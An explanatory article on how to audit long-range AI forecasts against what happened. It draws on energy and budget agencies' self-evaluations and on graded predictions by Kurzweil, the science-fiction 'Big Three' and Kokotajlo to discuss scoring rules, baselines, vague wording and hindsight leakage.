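# Checking long-range AI forecasts against what happened

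## What it means to audit a forecast of AI progress

A forecast audit compares dated past forecasts with what happened, using stated rules so that other people can repeat the comparison. For decades, researchers, companies and panels of forecasters have predicted how well artificial intelligence systems will do on tests, how much computing power will go into them, and when they will match people at some kind of work. The target dates of many of these predictions have now passed. Weather forecasters check their own work in the same way and call it verification. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists in a joint research group, likens a forecast to an experiment, which is incomplete until its result is known.

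The smallest unit of an audit is a row, which contains one forecast and everything someone unfamiliar with it needs to check it. Here is an example about an exam for AI systems called Test Q. Both the forecast and the exam are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "By 31 December 2025 a publicly available AI system will score at least 80% on Test Q, version 2, with one attempt per question." |
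| Date made | 1 March 2023 |
| Date due | 31 December 2025 |
| Probability | 70% |
| Outcome | Best score by the due date: 74% |
| Source of the outcome | The test-keeper's public leaderboard, in a copy saved on 5 January 2026 |
| Error | 6 points below the threshold; first score of 80% on 20 April 2026, 110 days late; squared probability error 0.49 |
| Verdict | Did not happen |

The verdict alone is weak evidence about the forecaster, who gave this result a 30% chance. A hundred forecasts at 70% would be more informative. If about seventy of the events happened, the forecaster would be well calibrated, which means that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. The squared error, (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49, is also informative only as part of an average. The six-point error is the distance from the threshold, not from the forecaster's best guess at the score, which the row does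 not contain. The auditor can give the delay in days only because somebody kept watching the leaderboard after the due date.

### Forecasts, scenarios, targets and roadmaps

Change a few words of the invented sentence and it becomes a different kind of claim, with its own way of failing.

This statement is a forecast because it says what somebody expects to happen by a date. If the forecaster had given no probability, the 74% score would have proved it wrong. When a forecast includes a probability, a single outcome can prove it wrong only if the probability was 0% or 100%. Any other probability has to be judged over many forecasts. The forecaster fails if events they called 70% likely keep happening half the time, or if a baseline (a simple rival forecast, such as "no change" or "the trend continues") does as well as they do.

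A forecast that begins "If spending on AI chips keeps doubling every year" is conditional. It fails only if the condition holds and the predicted event does not happen. The auditor therefore has two outcomes to establish, and if spending stalls, the forecast is void. Climate scientists routinely use such statements. The glossary of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2024), calls them projections and separates them from predictions because they rest on assumptions that may never come true. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, recommend more forecasts in this form. They point out that an official can learn little from a bare 20% chance about whether a particular policy would change it. The condition must appear in the forecast's original wording, though, because almost any failed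 forecast can be made to look conditional afterwards.

A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future. The IPCC's glossary states that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. The distinction is less clear in AI. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025 and meant to be plausible, follows one path from the systems of that time to AI that automates AI research. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working a future out in detail produces specific hypotheses, which have value even when a particular one is unlikely. A story that makes ten independent claims, each 90% likely, has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting them all right, so one wrong detail does not make the scenario a failure. An auditor can pick out the dated claims that the authors also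 expect to come true and treat those as forecasts, or can assess how fast events are moving along the scenario's path. A scenario can also fail before any of its dates arrive if its assumptions contradict one another.

A target is an outcome that an organisation says it intends to bring about by a given date. If an AI developer says "We aim to reach 80% on Test Q by the end of 2025", it is stating an intention. It may privately put its chances at one in three and announce the target anyway to hurry its engineers. If it reaches only 74%, an auditor can record a missed target, but cannot tell from the announcement whether the developer also made a forecasting error, because that depends on what it expected.

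A roadmap is a series of dated targets, often for a whole industry, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. It fails when a step comes late, and that may delay the steps that follow. Success is harder to interpret, as the history of Moore's Law shows. Moore's Law began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so firms planned their investment to keep pace with it. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It held partly because companies worked to meet it, so its success is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks.

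### Forecasts, backtests and revisions

The invented forecaster wrote a forecast in March 2023 and then waited to see what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach the gold standard. Researchers ask about events that are still open, record the answers, and score them as the events resolve, which can take years. Researchers who need results sooner run a backtest instead. They choose a past date, give a forecasting method only the information available then, and compare its output with outcomes they already know.

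When forecasters are tested on past questions, knowing when the answers are graded can reveal what they are. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the grading takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health. They found that the timing of resolution revealed the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another.

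Search engines leak more information from after the forecast date. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested the date filters meant to keep later documents from AI forecasters. One provider's filter removed every result dated too late but let through undated ones, which made up 61% of its results. With that evidence, Google's Gemini model earned a Brier score of 0.080. (The Brier score is the average squared error of the kind in the invented row; zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25.) No model came near that score on live evidence, and neither did the prediction market. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test as measuring recall while being presented as a test of foresight. It instead lets models read only a frozen archive of Reddit posts from before the chosen date, and compares each answer with the market price on that date.

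Those studies concern language models that forecast news events. Someone who extrapolates AI progress from a chart may not need a search engine, but hindsight still leaks in because the analyst already knows which trends held up when choosing an indicator and a curve to fit.

A single paper can contain both a backtest and a forecast. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six forecasting methods on 38 language models. In February 2025, they used one of the methods to predict results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software development. They predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best AI agents would succeed on 87% of its tasks, and agents built with less effort on 54%. The backtest is a reason to consider the method, and an auditor can check the two percentages against what happened.

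Forecasters who revise an open forecast report a change of mind, and nothing has yet proved either version right. Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of AI that matches people across most work was near 2027 when his team began writing *AI 2027*. It had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared, and to about 2030 by late 2025. Several newspapers covered the later dates as a delay. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this coverage contained substantial errors, and it has since published another update with its views as of April 2026. An audit should give each version its own row and date, and keep every row open until the event happens or the due date passes.

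### Benchmarks, training compute, scaling laws and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One of the best known, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), tests knowledge in 57 subjects. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. After that, the leading systems' scores clustered in the high 80s, and the test could barely distinguish between them. Researchers call this saturation, and leading benchmarks often reach it within two years of release.

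A score also depends on more than the system that earns it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes an observed score as, in simplified form,

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the system's underlying ability, p the way the testers prompt it or the tools they give it, r the computing budget for answering, j the judge or marking procedure, and ε random error. The function h is specific to one version of one benchmark. In the invented row, "version 2" fixes h and "one attempt per question" fixes part of r. The wording does not specify p or j, so a forecaster who lost by a point or two could dispute both.

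Training compute measures an input, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues estimate that it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010. Developers often don't disclose the figure. Costa's sample of 62 systems includes 27 whose developers had not released the model, and 19 of those had no public estimate of training compute.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. In the simplest version, error = a × C^(−b), where C is training compute and researchers find a and b by fitting the curve to existing models. If b is 0.05, doubling the compute multiplies the error by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.97, whatever the starting point. That regularity makes the formula tempting to extrapolate. However, the formula usually predicts a model's error at predicting text, so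 a forecast about exam marks or jobs also needs a way to relate that error to marks or jobs.

A time horizon expresses an AI system's ability as a length of task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation group METR, explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%; the 80% horizon is shorter. For GPT-5 the 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Agents typically finish several times faster than people, so this doesn't mean GPT-5 can work alone for two hours. Its chance of success also differs between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed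 at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. In May 2026 METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so this measure too can stop being usable before a forecast's target date.

None of these quantities measures what AI does to an economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and how it affects society. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

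### What an audit is for

In its guidance on checking weather models, the World Climate Research Programme lists several purposes for verification and warns that no single system can be the best for all of them. The same warning applies to audits of AI forecasts, which people mainly use to compare forecasters, correct methods, inform decisions and hold organisations to account.

Suppose a rival had put 40% on the Test Q forecast. Her squared error would be 0.16, against 0.49 for the original forecaster, so she would score better on that question. To call her the better forecaster, an auditor needs both people's answers to the same questions, given at about the same time, and enough of them for luck to average out. The auditor should use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their true probabilities. Scores on different sets of questions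 don't allow a fair comparison. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that people who forecast sport or weather may outscore people who forecast new social movements simply because their subjects come with more data.

That league table is less useful to somebody who wants to repair a forecasting method. They need to know that the Test Q forecast was too early, by how much, and why. Perhaps training compute grew as the forecaster assumed, but each doubling added fewer marks than expected. Finding such causes requires many forecasts from one method, with their assumptions on record and their errors marked as positive or negative. The forecasts also need to be sorted by type because, according to JWGFVR's guide, pooling unlike cases can mask differences in performance. For example, a method that predicts overly fast growth in compute and overly slow progress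 on benchmarks may look unbiased when the errors are combined.

Accuracy scores don't measure how useful a forecast is for making decisions, or how much harm its errors cause. The guide gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but nearly useless. At an airport, failing to predict fog is so harmful that forecasters may be right to predict it too often, even though this worsens their squared-error score. A government that wants warning of AI systems able to mount cyberattacks is in a similar position to the airport. Its auditor should sample only forecasts about that capability that were made early enough to act on, and should count missed events separately from false alarms.

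An audit meant to hold a forecaster accountable needs a complete sample. If a company has made forty dated public statements, the auditor needs all forty, because any selection invites accusations of bias. The auditor should separate targets from forecasts, give a verdict on each statement, and note any later change to its wording. This is better than an average score, in which nine trivial successes could hide one important broken commitment. *Measuring Forecast Quality*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), treats such checking as a condition of credibility for anyone who issues forecasts to users.

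### Why "long-range" can mean three years

Muehlhauser counts a forecast as long-range if it looks ten or more years ahead. Others use the same threshold, though the EA Forum reference page *Long-range forecasting* notes that there is no agreed definition. Even outside AI, the evidence tends to cover less than ten years. The "long-term" results in psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of expert political judgement mostly covered three to five years, because few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their target dates by then.

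The measures used to check AI forecasts are new. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, so no forecast of one can be ten years old yet, and a benchmark that saturates in two years cannot be used to check a forecast for year ten. Training compute also grows four- to sixfold a year, so a five-year forecast has to account for growth of about 1,000-fold to 7,800-fold. AI audits therefore often apply "long-range" to intervals of two to five years. The invented forecast ran for 34 months, and the one by Pimpale and colleagues ran for less than a year.

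The shorter usage is defensible as long as the interval appears beside every result. Sarma and colleagues caution that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-range, well-specified questions may not be on long-range, vague ones, and a good record on two-year forecasts is very little evidence of accuracy on ten-year forecasts.

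## How long-range forecasts have been checked in the past

Some forecasts by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, are old enough to check ten or more years after they were made. Its *Annual Energy Outlook* projects American energy production, use and prices, usually decades ahead. The agency has long compared old editions with what happened, and its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* covers editions going back to 1982. The most detailed tables are in the *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which tracks 27 quantities across the editions published since 1994.

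### Energy projections, edition by edition

Each quantity has a table with one row per edition and one column per calendar year. These are some of the entries for solar power, in billions of kilowatt-hours:

| Edition | 2010 | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 2010 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 18.3 | 18.7 |
| 2013 | – | 31.7 | 36.4 | 37.6 |
| 2016 | – | 37.6 | 81.0 | 115.1 |
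| 2019 | – | – | 100.2 | 156.4 |
| **Actual** | **3.6** | **39.0** | **93.4** | **163.7** |

Each row shows what the agency expected at one time, and each column shows how its forecast for a single year changed. The 2007 edition's figure for 2021 was 98% too low. Twelve years later the agency's figure was within 5%, but by then it was forecasting only two or three years ahead.

In the 2010 edition, solar power grows quickly until 2016 and then almost stops growing. One likely reason is that EIA assumes in its main projection, the Reference case, that current laws stay the same and tax credits expire on schedule. Congress extended the wind and solar credits several times, so the Reference case tended to be too low. EIA reports the whole gap without adjusting the old projections and explains this assumption in the text. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) also attributes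 the gap to falling technology costs, better-performing equipment and state rules that required renewable power. It does not divide the gap among these causes, so a reader can't tell how much of it came from the extended tax credits and how much from a poor forecast of solar technology.

Strictly, a forecast that assumes unchanged laws is void once the laws change, which nearly always happens within ten years. In the foreword to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the agency's head describes the Outlook as "not a set of predictions". That edition also renames the Reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline", as the consultancy Synapse Energy notes in *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy*. EIA still compares its past projections with what happened because this informs discussion of the models, and a void forecast is still worth examining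 for that purpose.

### Three ways to summarise the errors

The 2022 edition summarizes each table with two main numbers. The first is the average absolute percentage difference. If the true value is 10 and the projections in three editions were 11, 12 and 13, the differences are 10%, 20% and 30%, and the average is 20%. The second is the share of projections that were too high, which should be near 50% if the forecaster has no bias.

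| Quantity | Average absolute difference | Share too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81.3% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 70.5% |
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63.2% |
| Natural gas generation | 19.8% | 8.1% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| Coal generation | 48.8% | 97.8% |
| Net petroleum imports | 487.5% | 73.5% |

Both numbers are needed because an absolute difference doesn't show whether a projection was too high or too low. EIA's text mistakenly describes the projections for natural gas generation as 19.8% too high, although the table shows that more than nine in ten were too low. Readers can catch the mistake because the agency published the underlying figures.

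The 487.5% error for petroleum imports is so high mostly because it is measured as a percentage of net imports (imports minus exports). Net imports shrank towards zero before the United States became a net exporter in late 2019, so a moderate miss became an enormous percentage.

The averages also mix short and long forecasts, so EIA adds a third measure, the standard deviation of the percentage errors at each distance from an edition's first projected year. For total energy consumption, it rises from 2.3% after one year to 8.0% after ten. For coal consumption, it rises from 5.3% to 41.3%. A standard deviation measures how much errors differ from one another, so it can be small even when every forecast is far off. For solar power, it falls from 12.3% after one year to 0.2% after fourteen, but only two editions were old enough to have a fourteen-year result, and both were about 97% too low.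 Printing the average signed error beside the standard deviation would make such shared errors visible.

None of these measures shows whether the agency did better than a baseline, but its tables contain enough data to try one. The 2007 edition projected electricity sales of 4,580 billion kilowatt-hours for 2021, which was 20.7% above the actual figure of 3,795 billion. An assumption that sales would stay at their 2006 level would have been 3.3% too low. The same kind of assumption did worse than the agency in an earlier period. The 1994 edition's projection for 2010 was 7.6% too low, while assuming no change from 1993 would have been off by 23.8%. Auditors should choose the baseline before seeing the outcomes, because choosing it afterward would let them make the agency look good or bad.

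In the latest Retrospective, released in March 2026, EIA replaced the percentage tables with charts and a downloadable file of projections since 2005. The errors were in the same directions as before: the Reference case had generally been too high for total energy use and coal, and too low for natural gas production, wind and solar. The new format includes the alternative cases, in which the agency varies assumptions such as economic growth or the supply of oil and gas, so readers can check whether the stated range was wide enough. The range for natural gas was sometimes too narrow, as production in some years exceeded even the case that assumed faster development of the resource. Readers no longer get a ready-made error figure to compare with the last edition's.

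### Budget forecasters who grade themselves

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies the US Congress with budget projections, also has to assume that laws won't change, but it adjusts for this when it grades an old projection. Its staff first add the effects of every law passed since, using the estimates that they and the staff of Congress's tax committee made around the time each law was enacted. Failing to foresee a law therefore doesn't count as an error, but any mistake in CBO's estimate of what the law would cost does. People who evaluate old climate models make a similar allowance for the emissions that actually followed.

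That adjustment doesn't cover decisions made by the president's administration, and in 2025 those mattered a great deal. CBO (2026) had projected $76 billion in customs duties for the fiscal year. After the administration raised tariffs, the government collected $195 billion. CBO's convention is to count such changes as projection errors, because they can be hard to separate from everything else. It kept to the convention and printed a second set of results without customs duties:

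| Projection made in June 2024 for fiscal 2025 | With customs duties | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6% too low | 4% too low |
| Spending | 2% too low | 2% too low |
| Deficit | $214 billion too high | $95 billion too high |
| Deficit error as a share of GDP | 0.7% | 0.3% |

On either basis, the deficit error was smaller than the historical average of 1.1% of GDP. Reporting both results lets readers see how much the convention affects the error. CBO also avoids EIA's problem with petroleum imports by dividing deficit errors by GDP rather than by the deficit, which has been close to zero in some years.

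CBO (2024) reviewed its deficit and debt projections made from 1984 to 2023 and found that they were less accurate for years further ahead and tended to be too high. Its near-term errors on the deficit were similar to the administration's. This comparison is useful because both forecasters faced the same recessions and wars, so neither had easier years to predict.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must by law assess its own accuracy at least once a year. Where it can, it splits each difference between forecast and outcome in the public finances among four causes: later policy decisions, the economy, changes in how statisticians classify an item, and a remainder that it attributes to its own fiscal forecasting. OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) shows why the parts of a forecast need checking as well as the total. A July 2020 scenario put government borrowing in 2024-25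 at £116 billion, and the outcome was £152 billion. As a share of GDP, the two were broadly in line. But spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and receipts were £180 billion higher, so two very large errors had mostly offset each other. Both errors were largely due to unexpected inflation and later policy decisions.

The choice of that scenario is more questionable. The OBR's official forecast from five years earlier dates from March 2020, just before the first lockdown, but the report's main five-year comparison uses the July scenario instead. The OBR argues that this comparison is more meaningful, acknowledges that the scenario was not an official forecast, and puts the March figures in supplementary tables. Its argument is sound if the aim is to learn how to model a pandemic, but weak if the aim is to learn how far to trust a five-year forecast, because unforeseen shocks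 are one of the main reasons such forecasts fail.

### Forecasts made ten or more years ahead

Energy and budget agencies forecast the same quantities repeatedly, but predictions about inventions or social change seldom form such a series. Muehlhauser wanted to know how accurate those predictions had been. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose decisions often depend on events a decade or more away.

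Muehlhauser found a few systematic evaluations of large collections, among them studies by Albright (2002), Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), Fye and colleagues (2013), and Kott and Perconti (2018). He could not get a clear answer from any of them. He then commissioned the Fye team, whose methods he found unusually transparent, to grade a new collection of at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Mullins published the result in 2018, with spreadsheets listing every forecast and the evidence used to judge it. Muehlhauser thought nobody should draw major conclusions from that study either.

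Much of the difficulty in checking past forecasts came from vague wording. One forecaster wrote in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Another prediction from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist by 1991. The internet fulfilled it in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

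Even a precisely worded forecast could be hard to grade. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The graders found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to do some guesswork.

Even when graders could tell whether a forecast had come true, they usually couldn't check calibration, because the forecasts didn't include probabilities. In the exercises Muehlhauser saw, forecasters mostly gave no indication of confidence or used words such as "likely", which different readers interpret very differently.

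Muehlhauser also couldn't tell how hard the predictions had been. A forecaster can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years. Comparing the record with a baseline would reveal this, but few collections of forecasts included one. Tetlock solved the problem in his study of political judgement by fixing the possible answers in advance. If a border could expand, contract or stay the same, random guessing would be right a third of the time. Most long-range forecasts, however, aren't written as multiple-choice questions. The Fye and Mullins studies did compare their forecasts with random ones, but Muehlhauser found the comparison unconvincing.

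The Mullins study also shows how a grading rule can distort a result. Its graders treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978 a forecaster predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the forecast was decent by most standards. But employment had first reached 55% in 1985, so the graders marked the forecast wrong for being about five years out. Another forecaster predicted that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. This forecast gave no arrival date to grade, because it claimed that something would not happen. Muehlhauser notes that the graders gave many forecasts of this kind a timing error of zero anyway, which lowered the average error.

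Tetlock's study avoids most of these faults, and its results are less discouraging than their reputation suggests. Muehlhauser reproduces figures showing that experts' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 15 percentage points on questions covering one or two years, and by about 16 points on longer-term questions. Experts' ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones fell more, by roughly a fifth, on the longer-term questions. These results are some evidence that accuracy declines slowly over three to five years, but they provide almost no evidence about accuracy at ten years.

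### Early predictions about AI

The best-known study of early AI forecasts is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used a database of 257 predictions, made from 1950 onwards and collected by the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Most of the dates had not yet arrived, so the study could hardly grade accuracy and instead measured how many years ahead each prediction had placed human-level AI. This meant reducing every statement to a single date, which took some judgement when the original was vague.

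More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts. If people have been saying "about twenty years" for six decades, the earliest of them were certainly wrong, and the later ones show little sign of having used new evidence. The latest group to say "twenty years" could still be right. The sample may also over-represent people who expect something dramatic within their readers' lifetimes, if their predictions are more likely to be published and remembered.

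The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts are a better test because he attached many specific claims to particular years. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019. In 2010, Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of 147, or 86%, to be correct or essentially correct. Armstrong then split the same material into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-step scale from true to false. They rated fewer than half as true or weakly true. He repeated the exercise for 2019 with about a hundred statements and a new group of volunteers, who rated more than half as plainly false.

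Kurzweil's generosity to himself explains only part of the gap between 86% and less than half, because the two gradings also divided the text differently. The gap is still large for two gradings of the same book's predictions for the same year. One of those predictions was that people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Nobody publishes an official count of how the world's text is written, so even this prediction, which was clearly wrong, had to be graded from general knowledge. In closer cases, a sympathetic grader has plenty of room to mark a prediction correct. The drop in accuracy from 2009 to 2019 fits the idea that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, but the predictions for 2019 were also bolder, and the volunteers did not score difficulty.

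### What carries over to AI

AI forecasters have what they need to make a basic table like EIA's. A group that predicts the same quantity every year can keep each version and print it in its own row, with the outcome at the bottom. An auditor could also easily follow CBO in showing a result with and without a disputed item. If an AI forecast assumed that chip exports would continue and a government then restricted them, the auditor could report both figures and let readers choose. An auditor can also sort errors by cause, as the OBR does, but only if the forecasters wrote down their assumptions at the time.

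Long-run averages of forecast error are harder to produce for AI. CBO can call a 6% error in revenue ordinary because it has more than forty years of revenue projections to compare it with, and tax revenue means much the same thing in all of them. EIA can plot error against how far ahead it was forecasting because American power stations have reported their output for decades. There is no equivalent series for AI capability because benchmarks saturate too quickly.

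Official statistics change too. EIA stopped reporting the wellhead price of natural gas, so it had to use another price in its review. British statisticians raised their estimates of past GDP after the OBR had made its forecasts, which changed the base for measuring the errors. But a statistical agency normally announces such revisions and publishes the old years on the new basis, which the keeper of an AI benchmark has no duty to do.

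Some AI forecasts concern things that governments measure, such as electricity use or employment in a given occupation. An auditor can check these much as EIA checks its own forecasts, but the figures reflect many influences besides AI and may not change until years after a new capability appears.

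## Choosing the forecasts and fixing what each one said

EIA keeps every edition of the *Annual Energy Outlook*, so it doesn't have to search for its own forecasts. Predictions about AI are scattered through books, essays, interviews and forum posts, and few of the people who made them expected anyone to check them. An auditor has to decide whose predictions to include, find them, and restate them as claims that can be judged right or wrong. Each of these steps can bias the result.

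### Whose forecasts to include

The economist Tyler Cowen once asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future, and warned against choosing people who are famous for getting something big right. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) describes an audit designed with that warning in mind. He asked the research firm Arb to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were already known as the genre's "Big Three" and were famous for their stories. Arb graded only predictions from their non-fiction. It collected 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and offered $5 for every spreadsheet cell it changed after a reader's correction. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time.

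In *Futurist predictions*, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. Of those he could score, the best was right 10% of the time. People may get onto such a list by making bold claims, so it probably over-represents spectacular failures. For contrast, Luu added several accurate forecasters from memory, which he warns could introduce other biases. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, had a perfect record, largely because he made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad ones. Ranking by hit rate alone would put him above forecasters who made more surprising predictions and got some wrong.

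The auditor should therefore define the population of forecasts before anyone looks at the outcomes, and can draw a random sample if there are too many to grade. It also helps to start collecting forecasts before they fall due, as *2025 in AI predictions* does with exact quotations. Someone who starts later will miss forecasts that their authors have deleted or stopped mentioning, which are more likely to have failed.

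A collection can also count the same forecaster more than once. The database that Armstrong and Sotala used in 2012 has several entries each for Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others. Because the data were public, Grace was able to find a more serious problem, which she reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). One column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, but Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as showing who was an expert. They agreed with her. Their well-known finding that experts' dates look like everyone else's therefore has no support, and some people had been counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by people working specifically on human-level AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

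### Keeping the exact words

In 2025 the journalist Kevin Roose wrote that, probably in 2026 or 2027, one or more companies "will claim they've created an artificial general intelligence". An auditor who records this as "Roose: AGI by 2027" turns a forecast about announcements into one about technology. Roose also wrote that the broader shift to very powerful AI would be real, which is a separate and much vaguer claim. An auditor should save the whole passage with its date, preferably in an archive that the forecaster doesn't control, and copy out any probability or condition. If the forecaster gave no probability, the auditor should leave that field blank, because a number guessed from the forecaster's tone would be the auditor's own forecast.

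Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, makes it easy to establish what each forecast said. He fixed his predictions on 1 January 2018 and dated each one as "by" a given date, "no earlier than" a given date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049. His later comments go in a separate column, each with its own date. A "by 2030" forecast can come true in 2027 but can't fail until 2030 is over. A "no earlier than 2030" forecast fails if the event happens before 2030, and can't be confirmed until 2030 begins. Grading before the due date therefore produces only successes among "by" forecasts and only failures among "no earlier than" forecasts.

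Auditors need every revision of a forecast because one whose date keeps moving may never fall due. Luu cites Kurzweil, who wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this by 2029. In 15 years the deadline had slipped by 18 years, so an auditor who kept only the latest version would find nothing overdue.

### Splitting prose into claims

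Kokotajlo's essay "What 2026 Looks Like", from August 2021, describes one possible course of events for each year from 2022 to 2026. For 2023, it describes the biggest AI models as having about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), costing hundreds of millions of dollars and taking a year to train, and using a significant share of Nvidia's chip output. If this forecast is scored as a single claim, it is wrong if any part is wrong. Splitting it into four claims allows partial credit, but the four tend to be right or wrong together because they all describe the same giant training runs.

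Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's report on the 2009 predictions, argued about a similar case. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so a miss became a score of 50%, even though the second statement was nearly worthless. Another commenter pointed out that someone could predict that Moore's Law would continue just once, or make many separate predictions of it for laptops, supercomputers and so on.

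Suppose a forecaster makes four unrelated claims that come true and four versions of one claim that fails. The hit rate is 4 out of 8, or 50%, if the auditor counts every statement, and 4 out of 5, or 80%, if the auditor counts the four versions as one claim. Both rates are valid, so an audit should label related claims as a group and report both.

### Grading "What 2026 Looks Like"

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer graded everything in the essay's sections on 2022, 2023 and 2024 that he considered a meaningful prediction. He used Arb's two scales:

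| Score | Correctness | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clearly wrong | – |
| 1 | Ambiguous, or a near miss | Already common knowledge |
| 2 | Clearly right | Consensus among experts |
| 3 | – | Speculative, but in line with a trend |
| 4 | – | Beyond the trend, or unusually detailed |
| 5 | – | Prescient, with no trend to go on |

These were the correctness results:

| Year described | Claims graded | Clearly right | Ambiguous or partly right | Clearly wrong |
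|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **All** | **35** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

The totals in the bottom row of Spicer's table include an 8 and a 6, but those columns add up to 9 and 7. He reports an average correctness of 1.43, but the counts in the table give (19 × 2 + 9) / 35 = 1.34. Either way, more than half of the claims were clearly right, though the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

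The essay correctly predicted that AI revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so. One of its clearest failures was the prediction that many new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024. Other claims were barely checkable, such as "the hype is building", to which Spicer only added the year.

He spent about an hour on the grading, less than two minutes per claim, and relied mostly on intuition. This shows in how he graded one of the predictions he found most impressive, that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The model he first cited had used 3.5 × 10²⁴, which would have made the forecast 14 times too high. A commenter pointed him to xAI's Grok-2, which had used 3 × 10²⁵, and he changed the source.

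The difficulty scale is meant to stop forecasters from raising their scores with easy predictions. Spicer multiplied each prediction's correctness score by its difficulty score and averaged the products, which can range from 0 to 10. Someone who predicts only common knowledge and is always right gets 2 × 1 = 2. Asimov averaged only 0.82 for correctness but 2.50 on the combined measure, so he scores higher than that person, as he should. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37, though Spicer calls the comparison with Asimov somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead.

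However, multiplication would give a forecaster who knew the formula a reason to make wild guesses. A claim of difficulty 5 earns 10 points if it comes true, so with only a 20% chance of success it has the same expected score as a difficulty 1 claim that is certain to come true.

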